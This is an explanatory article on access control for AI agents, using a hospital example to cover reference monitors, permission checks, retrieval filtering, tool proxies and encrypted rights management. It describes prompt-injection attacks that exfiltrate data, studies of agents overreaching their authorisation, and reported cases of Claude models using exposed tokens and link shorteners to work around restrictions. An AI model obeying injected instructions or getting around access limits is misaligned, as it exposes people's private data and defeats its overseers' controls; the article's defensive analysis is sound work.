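# Keeping AI systems away from restricted data: access controls, internal monitors, and how they are specified and tested

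## How an AI system comes to read data, and where it can be stopped

Keeping an AI system away from restricted data means deciding which files, records and messages the system may read, for whom and for which tasks, and then enforcing that decision in software. Restricted data is data that a given system may not read at all, or may read only for certain people or purposes, such as a hospital's psychiatric notes or a company's payroll. The issue mattered less when language models were only chatbots that answered typed questions. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) write in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research, that the main worry then was whether the model would repeat something it had memorised from its training text. Newer systems query databases, search document collections, read mail and act on what they find, often with little supervision.

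### The routes by which data reaches a model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and computes which small piece of text, or token, is likely to come next. Software appends that token and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The text the model takes in at each step is its context. While processing the context, the network computes many intermediate numbers called activations, which differ with every input. The parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next.

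An AI system takes in some data during training, when developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust its parameters a little at a time so that its predictions fit that text better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them on public web pages and datasets obtained from third parties. It also uses conversations that users have agreed to share or sent in as feedback, and conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller collection, such as a hospital's past discharge letters, to fit an existing model to a particular job. What the model learns from all this text is stored in its parameters, not in a file with an owner and a list of permitted readers, so a check on file access cannot block it.

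Everything else comes in through the context, most simply when a user pastes text into the conversation. Checks on a hospital's file store don't protect a paragraph that a doctor copies out of it, and the copy may travel further than the doctor expects. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports a 2026 experiment in which the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys. Outsiders obtained some of the keys, tried them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.

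Retrieval brings in text that the user did not choose. In a typical design, search software turns each passage in a document store into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and does the same with the user's question. It then copies the passages that most closely match the question into the model's context before the model answers. Unless someone adds a permission check, the search can return passages that the user isn't allowed to read.

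A model can also request data through tools. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, define a tool as an operation outside the model that an application makes available to it, such as searching files or sending a message. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result is added to the model's context. An agent is a language model that repeats this loop until the task is done, choosing each action based on the last result. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a highly autonomous agent writes its own queries and retrieves more data than it returns, and nobody inspects each step. They also note that plain files, unlike databases, usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

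An agent may also keep a memory, where it stores facts and earlier results in one session and recalls them in another. A fact it stored while helping one person can then enter the context when it helps someone else. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) describes a design that checks who may see each stored item before the item enters the context. In 79 test scenarios, no forbidden fact got in. Summaries were harder to handle because a summary that blends facts meant for different audiences doesn't record where each fact came from, so the design withholds it from everyone except the owner.

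### A hospital's rules and the reference monitor

Consider a hospital that gives its staff an assistant, an agent with tools for searching three stores. Appointment data is open to everyone on the staff. Discharge records are open only to staff who are treating the patient, and psychiatric notes only to named clinicians. For a single patient the rules might look like this:

| Person using the assistant | Appointments | Discharge record | Psychiatric notes |
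|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | read | no access | no access |
| Nurse treating the patient | read | read | no access |
| Treating psychiatrist, named for the notes | read | read | read |

The table is a policy that specifies what the hospital allows, but not how software will enforce it. Access control enforces the policy by checking each request to read data and allowing or refusing it before any data is returned. Here, the assistant's tools could check the table whenever the assistant requests a record, and return the record only if the entry is "read".

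The classic standard for such a check comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson's panel recommended basing the design on a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of permitted accesses. The report draws the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side and files across the top, much like the hospital's table. The monitor applies the permissions of the user on whose behalf the program runs. When a receptionist asks the assistant a question, the monitor uses the receptionist's row, regardless of what the assistant's own account could open.

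The panel set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a hostile program can rewrite protects nothing. It must run on every access, and any programs that bypass it become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can justify certifying that it works in every case. Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a computer of the period. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that limit while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

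A language model is too large to verify as a reference monitor, the component that checks every request for data, because nobody can test billions of parameters against every possible text. An instruction in the model's context to leave psychiatric notes alone may well help, but it is only more text for the model to process. The reference monitor therefore has to be separate software that the model's output cannot alter.

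Anderson also listed what the concept assumes, including reliable identification of users, physical security and protected communication lines. If a receptionist sits down at a terminal where a psychiatrist is still logged in, even a monitor that works correctly will apply the psychiatrist's row of permissions.

### Why a system reads what it should not

Sometimes the permissions themselves are too broad. The hospital might connect its assistant through one technical account that can open all three stores, and rely on the model to decide who may see what. A receptionist who asks why a patient missed an appointment could then get an answer drawn from the psychiatric notes, even though no check had failed. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, privacy is hard to enforce for agents partly because an agent often has broader permissions than any single task requires, so one misdirected step can reach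 data far beyond the request. Files that employees have shared too widely cause the same problem.

Wide permissions do more damage when someone sets out to exploit them. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model acts on them against its user's wishes. The attacker may type them into the conversation (direct injection) or plant them in a web page, document or email that the agent reads later (indirect injection). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This can work because the model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. In the hospital, a referral letter from outside could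 carry a hidden line asking the assistant to include psychiatric notes in its reply.

Such text can come from companies as well as criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as part of its measures against abuse, had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, and that the company said it would stop.

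Models have become better at ignoring injected instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark in which an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a 2% chance is too high to protect psychiatric notes if an attacker can keep sending letters. Filters and training make a model less likely to obey an injected instruction, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that they don't limit what the instruction can reach if the model does obey it. Limiting that requires an authorisation check outside the model. David C relays a rule for setting this check, which is that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's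 letter would then have no more access to patient files than the stranger has.

An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved, because the extra data would help it finish the job. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. In their example, an agent asked only to draft a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. Of the 13 models they tested, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early on. The model that overstepped least, in 3% of runs, also completed the fewest tasks. The shortcut was seldom necessary, since at least one run succeeded without it for 86% of the tasks analysed. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke overreach,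 so the rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. Some tasks were also flawed, as a human audit of 20 found that only 70% had a feasible permitted route.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *OverAct* that all seven models they tested retrieved more private data than the request authorised. The best predictor of the excess was how specific the request was. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) audits what agents open as well as what they write. In some of its cases, an agent opens a file despite an explicit confidentiality warning in the file's properties.

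This has happened in workplaces too. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that loaded a whole file of passwords to get the single credential it needed. When the file was missing, the assistant read all of the machine's environment variables, the settings where programs often keep their keys. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 on unintended actions that Claude had taken on outside websites and described most of them as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

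### Before reading, during processing, before release

Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to write to a patient about a missed appointment, and the assistant's search finds the patient's psychiatric notes. The hospital can block them before the assistant reads them. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) places a rule-based gate at this point, which grants or denies access based on the user's role and relationships, without using the text of the request. Rewording the request therefore has no effect on the gate, and the assistant cannot disclose records that the gate withholds.

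If the notes do reach the context, the hospital can still halt the agent before its next action. Software can track sensitivity labels on text from one step to the next, or check the model's activations for signs of forbidden material. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a working control at this stage, though it targets a model's attempts to escape its testing environment rather than its use of restricted data. When a classifier flags such an attempt, the control blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

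Before release, a filter can check the finished letter and hold back anything it recognises as psychiatric. It doesn't check the other routes that Lahjouji and Colaco list, which are the queries an agent writes, the details it passes to tools, the notes it saves to memory and the messages it sends to other agents.

The early check cannot control what happens to data after access is granted. When the psychiatrist asks for the notes, the check rightly allows it. If the psychiatrist then wants a letter to the patient's employer, only a later control can keep the diagnosis out of it, because permission to read the diagnosis does not cover sending it to the employer. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, likewise warns that blocking all unauthorised retrieval does not control what an authorised user does next. It still concludes that checking access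 late in the process is far riskier than checking it early.

A model adds risk because each new token it produces depends on the whole context, so notes that have entered the context can affect the subject, tone and wording of everything that follows. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once data is in its context.

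Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and had it write a short story. A second model then had to pick which of two stories went with a given secret, where guessing would score 50%. The secret word appeared in none of the stories, yet the score was between 64% and 79% for five of the seven models. One model whose secret was "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument of amber-coloured wood. When told more strictly to avoid every association, most models steered so far from the subject that the avoidance itself became a clue.

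A secret in a model's context can leave a trace in its answers that a reader may not notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models that refused every direct request for a secret in their context. Most of the models' harmless answers to unrelated requests still carried statistical information about the secret. A judge that looks only for the secret in the wording would miss this.

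How much this matters depends on what the system writes. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret in Holtzman and West's experiment, apparently because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. An appointment reminder with fixed wording should be similarly safe, and a free-form letter much less so. Release filters also work well when the secret is an exact string. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched each response for a fixed set of known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. A hospital could protect patient numbers with such a filter, but it could not list every sentence that might reveal that a patient has depression.

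## Permission checks before the data is read

If software checks permissions before the assistant reads anything, nobody has to recognise a secret in free text afterwards. The check needs only the person's identity, the record requested and the rule governing that person's access to it. It fails mostly because the rules grant too much access or because the assistant reaches the data by a route that bypasses the check.

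### One request, step by step

Suppose a nurse who is treating a patient asks the hospital's assistant to prepare a handover note. Before reading any records, the model writes a request to the record-search tool for everything on that patient.

The tool's software first has to identify both the nurse, who logged in to the assistant, and the assistant, which logged in to the record system. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott, the security chief of the data company Immuta, says the first thing to find out about an agent is whether it has its own identity or works from its user's permissions. Neither identity should come from the model. If the model could fill in the nurse's name, a hidden instruction in a referral letter could make it give a different one. The surrounding software therefore takes the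 nurse's identity from the login session, which the model's output cannot alter.

The next step is to work out which rights apply. The simplest arrangement gives the agent everything the nurse has. Scott argues against this, because an agent may find ways to finish a task that nobody foresaw when granting the permissions. A stricter rule allows only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If U is the set of records the nurse may read, A the set the assistant may read for anyone, and T the set the task calls for, the effective rights are the records in all three sets:

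effective rights = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U contains the appointments and the discharge record, A contains all three stores, and T contains only the discharge record, so the assistant may read only the discharge record. If the treating psychiatrist asked for the same handover note, U would also include the psychiatric notes, but T would still exclude them. T is the hardest set to specify, because someone has to translate "prepare a handover note" into a list of records.

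The check runs in the tool's software, or in a gateway in front of the record system, after the model has written its request and before any record comes back. The assistant then receives the discharge record. The system could refuse the request for psychiatric notes, but a refusal that appears only when notes exist reveals that the patient has some. An empty result hides this, but the assistant might then write that the patient has no psychiatric history, which could be dangerous in a handover. The hospital can avoid both problems by returning the same sentence for every patient, saying that psychiatric notes, if there are any, are not available through this request.

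### Rights by role, attribute and resource

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives rights to a role, such as receptionist, and anyone who holds the role has those rights. An auditor can read the whole policy on a page. But roles work badly for rules that depend on the individual case. A nurse treats only some patients, and the list changes with every shift, so "nurse treating the patient" would need a separate role for each patient.

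Attribute-based access control decides each request when it is made, using facts about the person, the data and the circumstances. The hospital's rule could allow access if the person is a nurse, the patient is on that nurse's current list and the record is a discharge record. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a company-wide design that also covers agents. It records each person's job and seniority, the human who controls each agent, and an AI-generated description of what the data is about. The AI writes these descriptions in advance because running a model at every request would take too long. Such a system can cover files that nobody has labelled by hand, but it depends on the descriptions being right. If the AI has described a psychiatric letter as general correspondence, the check will release it to anyone who may read correspondence.

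A resource hierarchy arranges data as a tree, like folders on a computer, so that a right to one branch can cover everything below it. This saves work because one entry can grant access to a thousand files, but a careless entry near the top can expose many files by mistake. Systems differ in how strictly rights pass down the tree. In Unix, a user can have permission on a folder and still lack it for a file inside. Hospitals and companies usually need a mixture of methods, such as a hierarchy of records with an attribute rule that decides who may open each branch.

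### The confused deputy

An agent with broad access rights can show users data that they could not open directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on other people's requests, and it is confused when it uses its own authority instead of the requester's. The hospital's assistant is a confused deputy if it answers a receptionist through a technical account that can open all three stores.

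An agent can also obtain restricted data by passing a task to another agent with broader permissions. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security analysed thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks and found that some could give a task to another agent that runs under its own credentials. The first agent then receives output produced with the second agent's permissions, although each agent has used only its own. In the hospital, a scheduling agent might ask a clinical agent for anything relevant to an appointment and get back a summary that mentions psychiatric treatment.

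The remedy is to pass the original user's identity down the whole chain and apply the intersection again at each step, so rights can shrink but never grow. Scott adds that the next agent should have access only to what its part of the work needs, and only for that task. Companies often fail to revoke access afterwards. In a survey by the identity-security firm Delinea, described in Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI system's access when a session ended. Arrakis found that 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days and still had working connections, though some of those agents run only once a quarter.

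### Permissions worked out for each call

Agents commonly get access to all of an application or none of it. An agent that needs to add one meeting may also be able to read or delete every other entry in the calendar. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework that limits an agent's access to particular resources and actions. The framework treats the agent as untrusted and places the check between it and the application.

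A permission in AC4A pairs a place in a resource tree with an action. For a calendar, the tree runs from years to months to days, and a user might grant "2026, June: read". A grant for a month covers all its days. A wildcard can stand for any value, as in "every year, January: read". For the hospital, the tree could run from patient to type of record, with a grant such as "patient 417, discharge record: read".

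The developer of each application supplies two functions that do most of the work. The permission function takes a call with its actual inputs and returns the permissions that the call needs. The difference function takes a need and a grant, and returns the part of the need that the grant does not cover. AC4A starts with the full need and subtracts the user's grants one after another:

remaining need = difference(need, grant)

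AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those a call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose an agent asks for all events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, and the permission function translates this into reading January and February. If the user has granted read access only for January, February remains and AC4A refuses the call. Once the user adds read access for February, the call goes through. Permission to write in February would not help, because AC4A does the subtraction separately for each action.

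The developer can choose how finely to divide the data. The permission function could have returned the 46 individual days, and the user could then have granted exactly those. Rounding up to whole months is easier to program but forces the user to open the second half of February as well. The difference function can also be written to err toward overstating what is still missing, because that causes a needless refusal, while understating it lets the agent read data that nobody granted.

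AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that work through a web browser. A configuration file links parts of each page to resources. Before the page reaches the agent, the framework covers the parts that the agent may not see. Anything the file does not mention stays visible. This is convenient for logos and menus, but if a hospital's website gained a new panel with diagnoses, the agent could read it until someone updated the file.

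Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the framework on a flight booking with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the June calendar, the agent could find free dates in June but could not open July or add an event. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user gave permission for that booking, and it then needed separate permission to read the credit card. These chosen cases show that the mechanism works across three applications, but not how often its mappings would be wrong in daily use or how many interruptions users would tolerate.

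When AC4A refuses a call, the agent can ask the user for permission or look for another way to do the task. A language model can also propose the missing permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, the system grants whatever permission the model infers is needed, which Sharma and Grossman say provides no security beyond a log.

The AC4A paper describes the mappings as the main practical weakness. If a permission function lists only January data for a call that also reads February data, AC4A enforces the wrong limit and cannot detect the error. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent given write access to change one event could later use it to delete another on the same date. When a developer adds a new kind of data below an existing branch of the tree, old grants for that branch cover it automatically. If a hospital granted "patient 417: read" and later added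 psychiatric notes below that patient's branch, the grant would cover the notes without anyone having decided to allow it.

### Checking everyone who will read the result

Limiting an agent to data that both it and the user may read does not prevent a leak when the user is entitled to the data but someone else will read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes an example. Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob. Bob's message contains a hidden instruction that leads the assistant to look up a confidential revenue figure in Alice's mailbox and disguise it in the reply as an innocent detail, such as a proposed date. Alice may read the figure, so a check on her rights passes. She also reviews the draft and approves it, because nothing in it looks confidential.

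Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant may use a document only if every participant is entitled to read it. For a reply to Bob with a copy to Charlie, the permitted documents are those that Alice, Bob and Charlie can all open:

permitted documents = R(Alice) ∩ R(Bob) ∩ R(Charlie)

where R is the set of documents each person may read. If a document falls outside this set, the assistant must either get Alice's explicit consent or, when it sends messages without review, leave the document out of the model's context.

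With this rule, nobody has to inspect the reply for traces of a secret like those in Holtzman and West's short stories. If the model receives only what Bob can read, it can't leak a secret to him from the retrieved documents, however it words the reply.

The drawback is that the assistant may use fewer records with each added reader. When the psychiatrist writes to a patient's employer, who isn't allowed to read any of the hospital's records, the assistant would have to draft the letter without them or ask for consent. Asking for consent makes the assistant useful again, but a busy person then has to judge each document before seeing what the model will do with it. The check also requires a full list of readers in advance, so it can't cover a colleague to whom Bob later forwards the message.

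Bhatt and colleagues do not measure how much useful material the rule would exclude in a real company, and for document search they argue for the rule without testing it. They also note that permission lists change and can be wrong, and the rule repeats any mistake in them. Microsoft uses a related rule in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own files. A person may use a model only if they have access to all the files it was trained on.

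### Filtering before or after the search

Search tools usually return a fixed number of passages. A permission filter can run before the search, so that the tool searches only permitted passages, or after it, to remove forbidden passages from the results. Both methods keep forbidden text from the model as long as the filter runs before the results enter the context, but the two can produce very different answers.

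Suppose the nurse asks why a patient keeps missing appointments, and the search tool returns four passages. Ranked by closeness to the question, the first eight passages in the hospital's stores are these:

| Rank | Store | May the nurse read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Psychiatric notes | no |
| 2 | Psychiatric notes | no |
| 3 | Discharge record | yes |
| 4 | Psychiatric notes | no |
| 5 | Appointments | yes |
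| 6 | Discharge record | yes |
| 7 | Psychiatric notes | no |
| 8 | Appointments | yes |

Filtering after the search takes ranks 1 to 4 and removes three of them, so the model gets one passage. Filtering before the search removes the psychiatric notes and then takes the four closest remaining passages (ranks 3, 5, 6 and 8), so the model gets four passages it is permitted to see.

The tool can make up the shortfall by fetching more passages at first. If the nurse may read a share p of all passages, and these are spread evenly through the ranking, a search for n passages leaves about n × p after filtering. When p is 0.1, the tool would have to fetch about 40 passages to end up with four. The spread is seldom even, however, and a question about a sensitive matter brings the restricted passages to the top, so the shortfall is worst where the restriction matters most. If three of four results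 are removed and that count is available to the nurse or the model, it also reveals that the patient has psychiatric notes relevant to the question.

Filtering before the search has its own drawback, because the search index needs an up-to-date copy of the permissions. If a nurse leaves a ward at noon and the index updates at midnight, the search will keep returning the ward's records to the nurse for another twelve hours. Careful designers therefore have the system filter before the search, then check the few selected passages again against the current permissions in the record system.

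### Instructions compared with enforcement outside the model

A company can also hide tools from a model the way a search filter hides documents. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which an application sends a model a list of available tools and carries out the calls the model requests. Developers often give the model the full list and tell it in the prompt which tools to use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared that practice with a proxy, a program placed between the agent and the tools.

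The proxy uses tags to control access to tools. Each tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", each agent presents a signed token that contains its role, and a policy file lists the tags permitted for each role. When an agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those with permitted tags. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the tag again, in case the model has invented a tool name or copied one from an injected instruction. In a test on a single machine, the proxy's own processing took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with half a second or more for a typical model response.

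Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on real services and wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. The tasks were of four kinds: open requests for a forbidden operation, requests that only implied one, requests that claimed special authority, and requests that started with something harmless and led up to the forbidden step. Each model had to choose one tool from a set of 71 to 182. Uppala tested the models under three conditions: with all the tools and no guidance, with all the tools and a prompt that named the permitted ones and prohibited the rest, and with the proxy. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

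| Model | No guidance | Explicit list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, models chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68% of cases even when told not to, but those figures come from the condition without guidance. With explicit instructions, the range was 4% to 37%. The instructions helped Llama greatly, but a model's general ability did not predict how much they would help. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most susceptible to claims of authority. For example, when it was acting as an analytics agent and a supposed finance chief told it to override the controls and issue a refund, it chose the refund tool. It chose the forbidden tool in 96% of cases involving such claims without guidance and in 22% with the list.

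The test's design raises these rates because the tasks were adversarial, all three models were small, and the models had to choose a tool, so they could not decline. Uppala ran a separate test in which models could choose not to call a tool, using 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With instructions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. A stronger model that is free to refuse might do much better than the table suggests, though its compliance would still not be guaranteed.

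The proxy's zero, unlike the other figures, follows from its design, so more trials would not change it. The model's tool list did not include the forbidden tools, and a second check would have blocked any call to them. Without these checks, a model that made no errors in 200 trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 1.5%.

It covers only the choice of tool, however. If the hospital's assistant is permitted to use a "search records" tool that can open the psychiatric notes, the proxy will let the call through. The hospital still needs a check on the records themselves, such as AC4A's. Uppala also excludes a stolen signing key, a tool list altered by an attacker, and a permitted agent that passes the task to another agent with broader rights, which is another case of the confused deputy. A wrong tag or an overly permissive policy file would also let improper calls through,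 and the proxy would record no violation.

The proxy also does not always make the agent more useful. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with instructions to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy refused none of the authorised calls, so Uppala attributes the differences to how the models responded to a different list of tools.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no amount of training can make an instruction to a model equivalent to an enforced rule. Since instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of tokens, an attacker can imitate any text or pattern in text that marks a passage as a genuine instruction. A model trained to respect permissions still judges by content that an attacker may have written, and so does a second model that monitors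 the first.

The two researchers, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, present this as a theorem with a sketch of a proof. It establishes that some attack text has a nonzero probability of succeeding, but not how large that probability is. They say they aren't predicting that every system will be compromised. Whether the argument is decisive therefore depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. A shop might accept one wrong tool call in ten thousand, but a hospital probably shouldn't if attackers can send it as many letters as they like.

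In an alternative design, the model can only propose an action from a fixed list. An ordinary program then allows or denies the action based on the user's identity and the policy, and a trusted component carries it out if allowed. The program does not interpret text, so no wording can change its decision. As with Anderson's reference monitor, this guarantee holds only if the program is correct and every action passes through it. The program also does not prevent harm done through permitted actions, so a user who may send email can still send a harmful one.

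### Routes around the check

Restricted data can be exposed when those conditions fail, or when they hold but the permissions are wrong. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had discovered it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Copilot searches with its user's permissions, so in such cases the check correctly enforces a badly written policy. Employees had shared files too widely, and few people had noticed because the files took effort to find. Copilot removed that effort by searching everything its user could open.

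In another case, an employee bypassed the check. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* relays an account from the security company NordLayer. The employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the official MCP connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether a new API token, a key that lets a program log in directly, would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The company had restricted one connection to Confluence rather than the pages themselves, so the employee could avoid the restriction by using another connection. A proxy such as Uppala's has the same weakness if the tools behind it also accept requests that don't pass through it.

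Data can also leak after an access check has passed, through a channel that nobody recognized as one. ChatGPT runs each account's code in a separate container, a sealed-off environment that cannot contact other accounts' containers. In September 2026 the security firm Check Point showed that the containers could all reach one internal service for installing software, and that one account could read text another had left there. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers used this to pass instructions to a victim's agent, which fetched messages from the victim's connected Gmail account and left them where the attacker's session could collect them. The check on the mailbox did not block this because the victim had given ChatGPT access to Gmail. The attack also required the victim's agent to receive a prompt or a shared conversation prepared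 by the attacker. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that the channel had already closed by the time Check Point completed its report, and that OpenAI confirmed it had shut down the service.

Agents can find ways around access restrictions without an attacker or a determined employee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, one of which is working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Search Engine Journal gives two examples, both involving the model Claude Mythos 5. A local government's property map sent a working access token to every visitor's browser, and the model used it to query the map's server directly. On a state agency's public dashboard, the model used a token available to any visitor to query the database without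 paying. In other cases, models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had set on web addresses as a safeguard.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and the data in the two token cases was available to anyone who paid. A hospital can still learn from these cases. Both websites gave visitors a token and relied on them not to use it, and few people would have thought to look for it. A persistent agent will try the token as another way to finish its task, so the server has to check each request as if the agent had found every credential within its reach.

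### Permissions and monitoring

These incidents support an argument for monitoring what agents do instead of setting their permissions file by file. Companies have too many files to review, and agents find access that nobody meant to give them. The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), agents reached unapproved data at about four in ten organisations, and across the survey they touched roughly twice as much data as had been approved. In Delinea's survey, 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on what AI tools may access. They also reported or suspected that a tool had gone beyond its task in the past year. A monitor could detect that an agent preparing one handover note for a nurse has opened 400 patient records, even if the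 nurse's permissions cover each of them.

Monitoring often detects out-of-scope access only after it has happened. In Delinea's survey, fewer than one in five organisations had detected their latest case as it happened, and many needed a day or longer. By then the agent has read the data and may have passed it on. Only about half of the organisations checked AI access against their policy in real time. A permission check runs before the agent reads the data, and it doesn't need to recognise suspicious behaviour.

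The usual reply is therefore that permissions and monitoring complement each other. SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era*, an opinion piece, recommends giving agents only the access they need and monitoring them continuously. Anthropic has taken a similar course since its October report. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tests give little evidence that the tools would stop a new workaround. The company is keeping live internet access closed for its internal evaluations until it can establish that the safeguards are reliable. A hospital could also combine the two, with fixed permissions that keep the psychiatric notes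 out of the nurse's searches and a monitor that looks for unusual use of the records the nurse is allowed to open.

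## Encryption with access rules attached to the data

A permission check protects a record only inside the system that runs the check. If a nurse saves a discharge letter to a laptop or emails it to another clinic, the hospital's record system no longer controls who opens that copy. Rights management software protects copies by encrypting the file and attaching a policy that lists who may open it and what they may do with its contents. Anyone who wants to read a copy, wherever it is stored, must get the key from a central service.

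### How a reader gets the key

Microsoft's *How the Azure Rights Management service works* describes one such system, which protects Office files and email. Suppose a psychiatrist writes a note in Word and encrypts it. Software on the psychiatrist's computer generates a random key, K, and encrypts the note with AES, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. Each file has its own key, so a stolen key can decrypt only one file.

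The software then writes the policy, which lists the rights of each user or group and may include an expiry date. It locks the policy and K together with the organisation's public key. Anyone can lock data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it, and here the rights service holds that private key. The finished file has two parts:

body = Encrypt(K, note)

header = Encrypt(organisation's public key, K and policy)

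When a colleague tries to open the note, the colleague's software sends the header to the service, along with certificates that prove who the colleague is. The body stays behind, so the service never receives the note itself. The service unlocks the header and works out the colleague's rights. It then locks K again, this time so that only the colleague can unlock it, and returns it in a use licence:

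use licence = Encrypt(colleague's public key, K and the colleague's rights)

The colleague's software recovers K, decrypts the note and passes the list of rights to Word, which enforces them in its menus and windows.

Microsoft explains that a use licence stays valid for a set period, during which the service does not check the user again. This lets people work offline, but a nurse who leaves a ward can keep opening its files until the licence expires. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Azure Rights Management*, an organisation can also make some administrators "super users" with owner rights over all its encrypted items, which lets them open any item or, for example, remove encryption before sending records to an archive. An agent running under such an account would have the same access.

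### Where the mathematics stops

Someone without K cannot read the note, because there are at least 2^128 possible keys, too many for any computer to try. This protection holds whatever software the thief runs. But a reader with any right to the note receives all of K. No key can decrypt text for viewing but not for copying, so "may view but not copy" is only an entry in a list, and it holds only if the application enforces it.

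In Microsoft's system, the two entries are VIEW, the right to open a file and see its contents, and EXTRACT, the right to copy content out of it. Microsoft's *Understanding usage restrictions*, an older guide for a now-retired programming kit, says that to withhold EXTRACT, a developer has to disable Copy and Cut in both the main menu and the shortcut menus, block the keyboard shortcuts, and make the window reject copy commands from other software. Missing any of these steps leaves a way to copy the text. Microsoft still warns customers that applications differ in how they implement usage rights and advises them to test each one.

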